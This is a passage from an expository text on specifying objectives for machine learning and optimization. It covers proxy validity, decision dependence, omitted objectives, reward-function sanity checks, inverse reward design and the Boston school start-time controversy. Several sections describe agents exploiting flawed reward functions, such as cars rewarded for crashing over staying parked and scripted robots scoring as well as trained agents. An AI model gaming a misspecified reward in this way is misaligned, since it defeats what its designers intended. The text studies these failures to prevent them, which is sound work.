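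Each change of target was a practical response to missing data, but it also changed who would get an offer. If CarCorp matched people to dealers, someone with a score of 480 could still reach a dealer who lends to people with scores that low, but with the threshold, no dealer would hear about that person. Passi and Barocas do not conclude that matching was fairer, because it would have repeated any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions. They report that the team never openly discussed the ethics of either version.

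Passi and Barocas's most revealing evidence is a business analyst's explanation of the failure. The analyst said that people have thousands of reasons for bad credit, which makes it hard to tell one low score from another. That explains why the team could not predict credit scores, but not whether CarCorp could have sold better leads. A proxy can lead to an error of the third kind in this way, when people explain success and failure in terms of the proxy and stop asking the original question. This was one project, which Passi and Barocas chose because the work of formulation was easy to see in it, but they saw similar behaviour in several others.

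The travel company Booking.com waits longer before choosing between possible targets. *Learning to Match* (Mavridis, Estevez and Bernardi, 2018) describes how the company tried to predict whether travellers are flexible about their dates. Being flexible could mean that a traveller looks at many dates, books different dates from the ones on the screen, or would change dates only for a much better price. The developers consider how closely each target matches the idea, how easily a model can learn it and how many users it would affect. If several targets still look reasonable, they build all of them and compare them in randomised experiments.

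The developers also check whether a target leaves people out. A model trained on bookings learns nothing about visitors who never book. To detect this, they try to train a simple model to tell cases with a known outcome from cases without one. If this is easy, the two groups differ a lot and the target is badly biased. The broadband company could check its satisfaction survey the same way, by seeing how easily a model can predict who replies.

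Technical training alone does not seem to teach this skill. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) describes a class exercise with 37 students who had all taken a machine learning course. In the group working on organ transplants, some students described the task as deciding who should receive an organ, while others described it as predicting who would. A developer who wants to decide who should receive an organ can use hospital records to predict who would, and may not notice that this is a different task.

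### Checking a proxy

Developers normally test a model on data it has not seen. As Passi and Barocas point out, that cannot reveal a bad target, because the test data contain the same mistake as the training data. Jacobs and Wallach's checks apply to the target itself. The broadband company could run them on its proxy, the share of customers who do not ask again within 40 days:

| Check | Question | What the company could do |
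|---|---|---|
| Test-retest reliability | Does the measure stay the same if the construct has not changed? | Start the 40 days from the opening of the ticket, then from its closing, and compare |
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Read 50 tickets that count as solved |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover all of the construct and nothing else? | List the reasons why a customer with a difficulty might stay silent |
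| Convergent validity | Does it agree with a measure people already trust? | Phone 200 customers and ask |
| Discriminant validity | Does it follow something else instead? | Compare customers who use chat with those who phone |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that nobody used to build it? | See whether "solved" customers pay the next bill on time |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what people have good reason to believe? | See whether experienced agents solve more than new ones |
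| Consequences | What happens when people use it? | Ask agents what they would do to raise it |

Unreliability alone can make a measure fail. Jacobs and Wallach discuss statistical models that rate teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores. One New York teacher with 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching ability does not change that fast, so the score must have depended largely on something else. Another teacher's low score conflicted with excellent reviews from the principal, colleagues and parents, which shows a failure of convergent validity.

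Agreement between measures is less reassuring when they share a fault. Some American courts use a score called COMPAS to judge whether a defendant will offend again, with reoffending defined as a new arrest within two years. COMPAS would probably agree well with other scores based on arrests, but they would all miss crimes that led to no arrest and count false arrests as crimes.

Phoning customers is therefore the most useful check in the table, because it does not depend on the company's own records. Suppose the company phones 100 customers who used chat and 100 who called in. In each group, 80 did not ask again. But 70 of those who called in can now read their bills, compared with 50 of those who used chat, because many chat users gave up. The proxy gives both groups 80% and hides a gap of 20 percentage points, much as cost hid the difference in illness.

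The company might prefer to have a language model read each transcript and decide whether the difficulty was resolved. The model's decisions would need checking too, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* applies several of the same checks to language models used as judges.

Jacobs and Wallach warn against treating validity as a yes-or-no question, since it is always a matter of degree. They illustrate the checks with failures that other people had already discovered. In hindsight, comparing results by race would clearly have exposed the flaw in the health-care algorithm, but a team has to think of making that comparison first. The people who helped find the objectives are a good source of suggestions for which groups to compare.

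### Outcomes that past decisions have changed

A model trained on accurate records of the right outcome can still solve the wrong problem. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, describes a 1995 project to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The computer scientist Rich Caruana trained a neural network to predict which patients would die. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the network ranked the patient who died as the greater risk 86% of the time.

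A second program, trained on the same data, learned a rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Doctors explained that they often sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment kept many of them alive. If the hospital had followed the predictions, it would have given these patients lower priority and taken away the care that made them appear low-risk.

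Tal calls this target specification bias, which arises when the variable in the data does not match what decision makers mean by it. The doctors wanted to know how likely each patient was to die if all patients received the same care, but the records showed deaths among patients who received different care. The deaths were recorded correctly, so better labels would not have helped.

The effect of past decisions on recorded outcomes is called decision dependence. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, who tested whether language models account for it when they write predictive models, set out the mathematics. Let X stand for what is known about a person and Y for the recorded outcome. T is 1 if the person received an intervention and 0 if not. Y(0) is the outcome the person would have without the intervention. A model trained on all the records estimates

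E[Y | X],

the average recorded outcome among people with features X. Someone deciding who needs the intervention usually wants

E[Y(0) | X],

the average outcome if none of those people received it.

Suppose a child welfare agency wants to know which families are most likely to have a new referral if it offers them no services. It has invented no new measure and simply looks up its records for two groups of 60 families:

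| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Families that received services | 50 | 10 |
| New referrals among them | 5 (10%) | 1 (10%) |
| Families that did not receive services | 10 | 50 |
| New referrals among them | 6 (60%) | 12 (24%) |
| Recorded rate for the whole group | 11 of 60 (18%) | 13 of 60 (22%) |

A model trained on the recorded rates ranks group B as riskier. But without services, the risk is 60% in group A and 24% in group B. Group A looks safer only because the agency has been helping most of its families. If the agency followed the model, it would move services away from group A.

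The agency can use the families without services to estimate what would happen to everyone, but only under four assumptions:

1. Consistency: the recorded outcome is the one that goes with the decision the family actually received. This fails if some families listed as having no services got the same help elsewhere.
2. No interference: one family's services do not affect another family's outcome. This could fail for relatives who share a home.
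3. Ignorability: among families with the same X, whether a family received services is unrelated to how it would have fared without them.
4. Overlap: for every X where the agency needs a prediction, some families went without services.

The calculation then takes two steps:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y(0) | X, T = 0] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

Ignorability justifies the first step, because families that did not receive services are then typical of their group. Consistency justifies the second, because the recorded outcome for those families is Y(0). In practice, the agency trains its model only on these families.

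It can also keep all the records and weight them. Each family without services gets a weight w of 1 divided by the share of its group that went without, and every other family gets a weight of zero. The target is then E[wY | X]. In group A, one family in six went without services, so each counts as six. The six new referrals count as 36 out of 60, which is again 60%. In group B, the weight is 1.2, so the 12 referrals count as 14.4 out of 60, or 24%.

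Ignorability is the assumption most likely to fail, and the agency cannot check it from these records. Caseworkers may have withheld services from the ten families in group A because they saw that those families were coping well. If so, the other 50 have a risk above 60%. Or those ten may have refused help because their lives were in chaos, in which case 60% is too high.

Without this assumption, we can learn very little about risk from the records. If none of the 50 families in group A that received services would have had a new referral without them, the group's true risk is 6 in 60, or 10%. If all of them would have, it is 56 in 60, or 93%. The same reasoning puts group B's risk between 20% and 37%. These ranges overlap, so we can't conclude from the records alone that group A is at greater risk. The estimate for group A also rests on only ten families, so one more referral among them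 would raise it by ten percentage points.

Whether Y(0) is the right choice also depends on what the agency intends to do. To send services where they help most, it needs to know how much they reduce the risk. If the assumptions also hold for families with services, the reduction is 50 percentage points in group A and 14 in group B, so group A has both the higher risk without services and the larger benefit from them. But if services had reduced the risk in group A only from 60% to 55%, the families at greatest risk would have gained least.

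Correcting for decision dependence does not fix a bad proxy. A new referral means somebody reported a family, which depends partly on how closely neighbours, teachers and officials are watching. Zhang and Coston chose to study decision dependence because it has a definite remedy when the assumptions hold, while proxy errors have no definite remedy.

### When to stop

A rough proxy is often good enough when mistakes do little harm and people can see them. If Booking.com misjudges a traveller's flexibility, the traveller ignores a suggestion. A team deciding who gets medical care or which families to investigate needs better evidence for its proxy, which it sometimes cannot get.

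One test of an objective is whether the team can observe the true outcome for at least a few people. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend collecting it for a small sample when collecting it for everyone would cost too much. A hospital could examine 300 patients thoroughly and compare the results with the proxy. If nobody can say what that examination would involve, the team doesn't yet have a construct to measure.

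For some constructs, the true outcome cannot be measured. No one has a full record of crimes, for example, so Zanger-Tishler and colleagues simulated offending for 25,918 people arrested for felonies in one American county. Adding neighbourhood to the model improved or worsened its predictions of crime, depending on how they assumed neighbourhood and offending were related. Simulations like this show a team how much its results depend on its assumptions. If plausible assumptions lead to different decisions about who stays in jail, and no available evidence can show which are correct, the team should not build the model.

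A project should also stop, at least for the people concerned, when there is no overlap. If the agency had given services to all 60 families in group A, neither formula could recover their risk without services. The agency could learn it by withholding services from some of them, but that would put children at risk.

Disagreement about the construct is another reason to stop. Jacobs and Wallach observe that many disputes over how to measure fairness are really about what fairness is, and that mathematics makes it harder for the people affected to join these disputes. The team can write down which meaning it is using and carry on, unless those people reject that meaning. In that case, a better proxy for it will not help, and the team has to go back to agreeing on a purpose.

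CarCorp's project ended for a weaker reason, the model's inaccuracy. The company would probably have used a model that predicted credit scores well, even though few dealers had supplied the decisions needed to check it. Accuracy should not have decided the matter either way. Zhang and Coston go further and say that even a valid model may not be worth deploying in child welfare, where people also have to consider surveillance and agencies' power over families.

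A company can stop a prediction project and still address the concern behind it. CarCorp could have paid dealers to report which loans they approved, which is roughly what its data scientists had suggested. The broadband company can go back to the old bill without predicting which customers find the new one confusing.

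## Checking a specification before optimizing it

Once a team can measure its objective, it will want to start optimizing, and it will probably track accuracy, reward or the optimality gap. Accuracy is the share of a model's predictions that match the target. Reward is the total score an agent collects under its reward function, the rule that scores its behaviour in training. The optimality gap is the difference between a solution's score and the best possible score. All three measure performance against the chosen objective, so all three can be perfect even when that objective describes the wrong problem.

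Suppose a support team has ten units of effort to split between speed, s, and care, c. More of either helps customers, but each extra unit helps less than the one before. The true value of the team's work is

V = √s + √c, where s + c = 10,

but its objective counts only speed:

f = √s.

| Speed s | Care c | Score f | Optimality gap | True value V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 1.75 | 4.24 |
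| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 0.93 | 4.47 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 0 | 3.16 |

As speed goes from 2 to 5, the score and the true value rise together. Customers asked then would say things were getting better, and the team might stop asking. Beyond 5, further increases in speed lose more value through reduced care than they add. At s = 8 the true value is back to 4.24, where it started. At s = 10 the optimality gap has closed, but the true value is only 3.16, and a better optimizer would only reach that point sooner.

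### What happens to an omitted objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version of this result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person wants more of several attributes of the world. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum value. The machine's objective increases with some of the attributes but omits at least one.

If the machine's optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the machine could lower an omitted attribute slightly without affecting the score, then use the freed resources to raise an attribute that counts toward the score. The score would go up, so the machine would not have finished optimizing.

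That is what happened to care. The outcome is not always bad, since people may care very little about what the objective omits. For the loss to be as large as anyone cares to name, two more conditions must hold:

1. For every level of value u, the feasible states worth at least u form a compact set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u.
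2. At least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor.

When both conditions hold, optimization eventually pushes the true value below u, whatever u is. Diminishing returns make the first condition likely. Under some technical assumptions, it holds if the value gained per unit of resources never rises as an attribute increases and approaches zero.

The support team never does worse than 3.16 because care cannot fall below zero. Other attributes, such as a company's reputation, could fall much further.

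Choosing more carefully which attributes to include in an objective may not help. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, the designers of a content feed care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the community's well-being. They put revenue and engagement in the objective because these are easier to measure. Total value rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same thing happens with every other pair of attributes.

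One of two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to make the machine hold every attribute omitted from its objective at its current level, so that any gain in score is a real gain. But this requires someone to know which attributes to protect, and the objective was incomplete because nobody had listed them all.

The other remedy is to update the objective regularly so that it always covers the attributes where a little more effort matters most. At s = 2, a small increase in speed adds twice as much value as the same increase in care, so speed alone is a good objective there, but it stops being one at s = 5. The machine must also avoid wasting resources, because otherwise it could ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before anyone updated the objective.

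### Why a statistical correction does not help

Decision analysts know another reason why optimized results disappoint. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies what happens when someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate.

Suppose three projects are all worth exactly zero, and an analyst estimates each one with a random error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average. Whoever picks that project expects about that much but gets zero, because choosing the highest estimate tends to select the one with the most favorable error.

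Smith and Winkler recommend "disciplined skepticism", which means using Bayesian methods to shrink each estimate towards the average for similar projects. If the true values vary as much as the errors do, each estimate moves halfway to the average, so an estimate of 2 becomes 1 when the average is zero. If the assumptions behind the adjustment are right, the chosen project's true value will, on average, match its adjusted estimate.

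Statistical shrinkage doesn't help the support team, because their scores contain no errors. Even if the team measured speed with some noise, shrinking all the scores by the same proportion would still leave s = 10 with the highest score. Shrinkage can correct an estimate of the quantity someone chose to measure, but it can't add a term for care.

### Describe the perfect optimum

The easiest way to check an objective before running an optimizer is to describe the best possible result under that objective and ask who would object to it.

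The broadband company agreed to solve as many customer problems as possible within a monthly spending limit. Suppose the limit is £10,000. This month, 4,000 customers have a question about their bill, each costing £2 to resolve, and 200 have a broken line, each costing £50 to repair. The assistant solves the most problems by answering all the bill questions for £8,000 and repairing 40 lines with the remaining £2,000. It solves 4,040 problems and leaves 160 households without internet.

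Those households would object, and the directors can work this out on paper. If they decide to repair every line first, the repairs alone will use up the £10,000. They then have to decide for themselves whether to raise the limit or leave bill questions unanswered, instead of letting the count determine it.

It also helps to ask what the system could damage without losing any reward. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) includes this question in a list of eight sanity checks for reward functions. If a self-driving car earns reward for progress but not for passengers' comfort, it loses no reward by accelerating and braking as hard as it can.

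Another way to test an objective is to write a deliberately bad solution and score it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which AI models write reward functions, train agents on them and revise the functions. In some of the tests, a simulated humanoid robot has to walk or crawl. The researchers scripted two routines for the robot: hopping while facing backwards and rocking in place. Both scored about as well as the best trained agents on the reward functions supplied with the tests. Since the scripted routines involved no training, the fault lay in the reward functions rather than the learning process.

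People can object only to consequences they think of, so this check works better with a varied group. The people affected can also run the check themselves.

### Rank some outcomes by hand

People often find it hard to score an outcome but easy to say which of two is better. A team can therefore rank a few outcomes by hand and check whether the objective gives the same order.

Knox and colleagues checked reward functions from published research on autonomous driving by comparing a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. Of the nine reward functions for which they could calculate totals, seven gave the car that crashes a higher total reward.

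Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned the comparison into a number called the trajectory alignment coefficient. (A trajectory is everything that happens in one run of an agent.) If neither ranking contains ties, and P pairs of outcomes are in the same order in both rankings while Q pairs are in opposite orders, the coefficient is

(P − Q) / (P + Q).

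A rank correlation coefficient can measure how closely a reward function's ranking of outcomes matches a person's, from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. In one example, a safe trip earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A fourth option, driving with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash, earns an average of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points. The reward function therefore ranks this risky drive above staying parked, while a person would probably rank it below. If so, the two rankings agree on five of the six pairs of options and disagree on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

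Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from reward, to choose between pairs of reward functions for a simple game. Participants picked the function that trained the better agent 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions and a ranking of 12 outcomes, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient.

The ranking came from the game's own measure of success, not from a person. The study therefore shows that the coefficient helps people use a correct ranking, but it doesn't show that experts can supply one. It also leaves out the time an expert would need to produce a ranking.

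In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners a harder task. They had to set eight weights in the reward function for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. One researcher acted as the expert and judged pairs of video clips. Six participants saw the coefficient each time they changed a weight, and the other five did not.

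Agents trained on the first group's reward functions landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the second group. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Participants with the coefficient still adjusted their weights 44 times on average.

Developers can also use the coefficient to avoid wasted training. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a language model writes many reward functions for a racing game, and the system keeps those that agree best with recorded preferences before training any agents.

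Some other measures compare two reward functions directly. According to *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one of these, EPIC, gives an upper limit on how much performance an agent can lose by learning from one reward function when the other is correct. But a team can use EPIC to check a specification only if it already has the correct reward function, in which case it doesn't need to check.

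The choice of outcomes matters more than the formula. Suppose someone ranks the support team's results at s = 2, 3, 4 and 5. The true value and the score both rise at every step, so the coefficient is a perfect 1. Adding s = 10 creates four new pairs, all in opposite order in the two rankings, so the coefficient falls to (6 − 4) / 10, or 0.2.

Muslimani and colleagues recommend choosing outcomes that differ in kind, and found that 12 outcomes gave nearly the same results as 1,200 in their simple game. The sample should also include the perfect optimum from the earlier check, because the optimizer works toward it and people are unlikely to have seen anything like it.

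### Work out what the weights imply

Two objectives can rank a few outcomes identically and still make very different trade-offs. The remaining check is to turn the weights into a question someone can answer from experience.

In the driving example, let p be the chance that a trip succeeds. The reward function treats driving and staying parked as equally good when

10p − 50(1 − p) = 0,

which gives p = 5/6. It therefore favours driving as long as fewer than one trip in six ends in a crash. If a full trip is 10 km and crashes happen halfway, that is one crash every 55 km. A team that wanted at most one crash every 100,000 km would need a penalty of about 100,000 points instead of 50.

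Knox and colleagues did this calculation for the same nine reward functions. Even under the strictest, a car would count as acceptable if it crashed about 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old American drivers. Real safety standards apply to all of the functions except one, which came from work on a racing video game.

A huge crash penalty can teach an inexperienced agent never to move. This is a problem with training, and permanently lowering the penalty to fix it changes what the agent is supposed to achieve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with an agent that already drives reasonably well, or raising the penalty to its true value as the agent improves.

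The broadband company can do the same calculation for its assistant. In the trial of 1,000 contacts, the thorough version solved 800 troubles in 9,000 minutes and the brisk version solved 400 in 3,000 minutes. Suppose a developer gives one point for each solved trouble and subtracts a small amount for each minute:

| Points lost per minute | Minutes that one solved trouble is worth | Thorough version | Brisk version |
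|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 350 | 250 |
| 0.10 | 10 | −100 | 100 |

Weights of 0.05 and 0.10 select different assistants, though both look harmless in a line of code. The thorough version solves 400 more troubles but takes 6,000 more minutes, so the choice depends on whether a solved trouble is worth more than 15 minutes. The finance director could answer that question, but probably has no opinion about the weights themselves.

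Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, propose asking such questions first and calculating the weights from the answers. They use Keeney's method to find fundamental objectives, then choose measurable outcomes for each objective. To set the weights, they ask "would you rather" questions about invented outcomes. Each answer rules out every set of weights that would imply the opposite preference, and the next question is chosen to rule out about half of the remaining sets.

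Comparisons may also work better than a longer description of the goal. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) studied reward functions for setting pandemic lockdown rules, giving insulin to people with diabetes and driving on a highway. When they asked Gemini 3 to write these functions, giving it an extremely detailed description of the intended reward often produced no better result than giving it none.

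One method has language models suggest what to measure, then sets the weight of each measure from comparisons between imagined outcomes. For example, a comparison might be between a few critical Covid cases under a long, strict lockdown and more cases under looser rules. The two outcomes differ in at most two respects, to make them easier to judge.

The resulting reward functions matched the intended ones much more closely. But the preferences came from a known reward function or from a language model, so the experiments do not show how well people would answer.

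### Why trial and error is a poor substitute

Most designers skip these checks. They write a reward function, train an agent, watch what it does, and adjust the function until the behaviour looks right. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way, as had 92% of the 24 experts whom Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*.

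Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design reward functions. Most were graduate students, and all had studied reinforcement learning or used it in research. They had an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had to spend as much time as possible not hungry, but it could eat only when it was not thirsty. Participants chose how much reward the agent got for each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

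More than half of the participants (53%) submitted a reward function that failed to describe the task. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the functions worked, but only 47% worked when the two were in opposite corners. A participant who watched an easy layout could therefore have seen excellent behaviour from a faulty reward function.

Most participants judged each state separately, without considering the total reward the agent could collect over time. One participant gave the agent 0.3 points for every step it spent hungry but not thirsty, reasoning that this was better than being thirsty. The agent's best strategy was then to stay at the water and drink forever.

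Trial and error also fits a reward function to one learning algorithm. In one study, 22 participants tried several functions and submitted one that worked in the easiest layouts. Of these, 15 had abandoned a function that did much better than the one they submitted when used with at least one standard algorithm. The study used a single simple game with a known measure of success. Designers of real systems often lack such a measure, which probably makes their mistakes harder to see.

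Many designers add rewards for behaviour they expect to help, a practice called reward shaping. Knox and colleagues found it in 13 of the 19 driving papers they reviewed. One paper penalized changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. In the grid experiment, Booth and colleagues found that 97% of participants shaped their rewards, although every available algorithm could learn without it.

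Shaping turns a means into an end, and *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a small reward for a means can cause severe harm. In the paper's example, reaching the goal earns a large reward but is followed by a long wait. Suppose the goal is worth 100 points, the wait lasts 1,000 steps, and a stage on the way to the goal earns 5 points a step. An agent that pursues the goal averages about 0.1 points a step, far less than the 5 it would get by staying at the intermediate stage forever.

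Watching a trained agent more carefully does not always help. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers rated videos of trained agents. Their judgments of whether an agent had completed its task matched the official scores fairly well for a robot arm (a correlation of 0.78) but poorly for a humanoid robot (0.26). Force is also hard to see in a video. In another test, a robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

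Testing only in difficult situations would miss some faults. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that searches for situations where a reward function might lead to bad behaviour. In one of them, a simulated car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, a situation a tester might have dismissed as too easy.

Knox and colleagues accept changing a reward function after watching an agent if the designer has learned something from its behaviour about what the task should be. The change should reflect that new understanding, not just make the agent look better.

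### Treating the objective as evidence

These checks depend on people finding the fault in time. Some researchers instead design systems that do not take the stated objective literally. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Inverse Reward Design* that designers write a reward function with particular situations in mind, so the function is good evidence of what they want in those situations and weaker evidence elsewhere.

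Their method starts with a set of objectives the designer might really have, and applies Bayes' rule:

P(true objective | stated objective) ∝ P(stated objective | true objective) × P(true objective).

The middle term is the chance that a designer with a given true objective would have written this reward function for the training situations. It is high if the function leads to behaviour in those situations that is good by that objective. When the system meets a new situation in which the likely objectives favour different actions, it plans cautiously.

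Suppose the support team's developers wrote √s while human supervisors kept care, c, fixed at five units. An assistant that maximizes √s would behave the same there as one that maximizes √s + √c. The developers' choice of √s therefore gives no reason to favour either objective, and if both seemed equally likely beforehand, they still do.

The assistant later gets control of all ten units. If it follows the objective literally, it spends everything on speed, for a true value of 3.16. If it instead maximizes the average of the two candidates, √s + ½√c, it chooses s = 8 and c = 2, for a true value of 4.24. The best possible value is 4.47, so taking the uncertainty into account recovers most of the loss.

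*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends this idea to several settings. Designers write a separate reward function for each setting, and the method combines these functions into a probability distribution over the true objective.

Inverse reward design uses a reward function that someone has already written as evidence of what they want. In an assistance game, the machine can keep learning what the person wants. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes an assistance game as a cooperative game between a person and a machine. The machine pursues the person's reward but, as in Stuart Russell's version of value alignment, has to infer it from behaviour.

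This gives the assistant a reason to ask questions. If it acts on the average of the two candidates, its expected value is about 3.54. If it asks first, it will choose s = 10 or s = 5 depending on the answer, and its expected value is about 3.82. Asking is worthwhile as long as any loss from asking is less than 0.28.

### When the right objective is not a candidate

Both methods depend on which candidate objectives are included. Suppose the developers were unsure how customers value speed and gave the assistant two candidates, √s and s, without thinking to include care. Both candidates rise with speed, so the assistant spends all ten units on it, whatever probability it assigns to each, just as it would if it had taken √s literally. It gains nothing by asking which candidate is right, because the answer would not change what it does.

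Under Bayes' rule, an objective that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero, whatever evidence arrives. For example, if an assistant assigns zero probability to the objective of replying carefully, it can explain customers' complaints about careless replies only as mistakes or as comments on speed.

The developers could make the set larger, but a set written by one developer will probably have gaps, since people overlook even their own objectives. They could also add a general rule against changing anything the objective does not mention. In this example, the rule would stop the assistant from doing anything, because any increase in speed takes effort away from care. It would keep the team from falling to 3.16, but it would also prevent the improvement from 4.24 to 4.47.

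Muslimani and colleagues state a similar assumption in their Lunar Lander study, that the eight features are enough to express what the expert wants. If the coefficient stays low however people adjust the weights, that suggests the assumption is false. With the five support outcomes, every positive weight on √s gives the same coefficient, 0.2.

The team can tell from that number that something is wrong, but not what is missing. To find out, they can ask the person who ranked the outcomes why s = 10 came last. If the person says the replies were careless, the missing objective is care in writing them.

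## Revising the problem by showing people candidate solutions

People who rank a careless support team last can usually say what is wrong with it, because they have a specific result to look at. Analysts who use interactive optimization rely on this. They solve a draft of the problem, show people the solution, and revise the objectives or constraints based on the feedback.

The Boston and San Francisco school districts worked with some of the same researchers on what time each school should start. Boston dropped its new schedule within weeks of approving the policy behind it, while San Francisco put its schedule into effect.

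### How Boston chose its objectives

Boston spends more than a tenth of its $1 billion school budget on transport. One bus can serve several schools each morning if they start at different times, so start times affect how many buses the city needs. Under a 1990 policy, schools started at 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30 and were supposed to swap times every five years, but the district never enforced the swaps. By 2017, 74% of high school students started before 8:00, although medical research links early starts to depression and poor grades in teenagers. Elementary schools in richer neighbourhoods tended to start later than those in poorer ones.

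*From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) describes how the researchers helped the district look for a better schedule. Officials first asked parents and staff to rate their preference for every start time between 7:00 and 9:30 on a scale of 1 to 7, and the researchers combined the answers into a preference score for each possible schedule. Even a slight improvement in that score was expensive, and each additional point could take dozens of extra buses.

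Parents at the same school also disagreed, so officials decided that an average of their preferences meant little. They turned to broader goals that people seemed to share: start more high school students after 8:00, send fewer elementary pupils home after 4:00, give priority to schools with many special-education students, and move money from buses to classrooms. They also wanted the result to be fair to different groups of students.

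The researchers turned each goal into a cost C, and the district gave each cost a weight w. The best schedule was the one with the lowest total:

w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + … + wₙCₙ

Some penalties in the model depend on a single school. To discourage early high school starts, for example, the model can add a large penalty for every high school that opens at 7:30. Bus costs depend on pairs of schools, because a bus that finishes at one school can go on to another only if the second starts late enough and is close enough. The model therefore has a cost for each pair of schools at each pair of start times.

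The researchers explored tens of thousands of trade-offs between these goals. District officials considered several of the resulting schedules, but families had not seen any of them.

### The schedule and the protests

In December 2017, the Boston School Committee unanimously approved the goals, and the district published a schedule for the following autumn. The share of high school students starting before 8:00 would fall from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary students leaving after 4:00 would fall from 33% to 15%. The schedule would save an estimated $12 million to $18 million. About 54% of students in every major racial and ethnic group would start between 8:00 and 9:00. Under the old schedule, the highest share for any of these groups was 39%, among white students.

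This required changing the start times of 105 of the city's 125 schools, as WBUR's *Conflict Erupts Over New BPS Start Times* (2017) reported. The median change was an hour. At 17 elementary schools it was two hours or more, according to *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017), and nearly 9,000 people signed a petition against the plan.

Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers University, describes the reaction in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*. Start times at some elementary schools would move from 9:30 to 7:15. Parents complained about lost sleep, the cost of after-school care and having children on up to three bus schedules. Protesters at a School Committee meeting carried signs reading "Families over algorithms" and drowned out the superintendent.

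The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights and Economic Justice also opposed the plan, although the researchers had designed it partly to help poorer and minority families. On 22 December, the district decided not to go ahead.

### Did the model leave out the size of the change?

None of the district's main goals gave it a reason to keep a school's start time close to the old one. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, which the researchers wrote with Boston school officials, attributes the opposition to the size of the change. This explanation also fits the civil-rights groups' argument that lower-income households have less flexibility to begin with and would find it hard to adjust.

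But the researchers and the district had considered change, whereas the business students failed to list objectives they cared about. Bertsimas and colleagues include "limiting change" among the objectives they explored with the district. In an earlier essay in The Regulatory Review, Goodman reports that administrators told the School Committee they had chosen their goals over others, including "minimizing overall change in the system". There was a respectable argument for this choice, since the old times favoured wealthier families and a penalty on change would have protected some of their advantage.

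The district therefore knew about the objective but underestimated how much people cared about it. Asking people to list more objectives would not have prevented this mistake.

How the model measured change would have mattered too. Moving four schools by 30 minutes each and moving one school by two hours both add up to 120 minutes, so a penalty on total change would be the same for both. If the model squares each change first, the penalty is 3,600 for the four small moves and 14,400 for the large one. The researchers' model could have used either formula. It could also have ruled out extreme cases, as the technologist Joi Ito points out in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*. Ito's example is a school day that ended at 1:30 p.m., which some parents found particularly exasperating.

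### Did the consultation ask the wrong questions?

In *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), a presentation to the School Committee, Boston Public Schools reported engaging about 20,000 people, but roughly half of that figure was website views. Most of the rest came from a survey answered by 6,365 parents and 2,102 staff. Only about 300 community members met officials at the district's 17 events.

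People gave the district accurate but incomplete information about what they wanted. They wanted high schools to start after 8:00 and complained about elementary pupils leaving after 4:00, and the schedule greatly improved both. WGBH's *Parents demand district ditch early classes for elementary students* (2017) found that parents generally objected to the 7:15 elementary starts that the district said later high school starts required, not to the later high school starts themselves. According to The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018), few parents had understood that starting high schools later would lead to earlier elementary starts.

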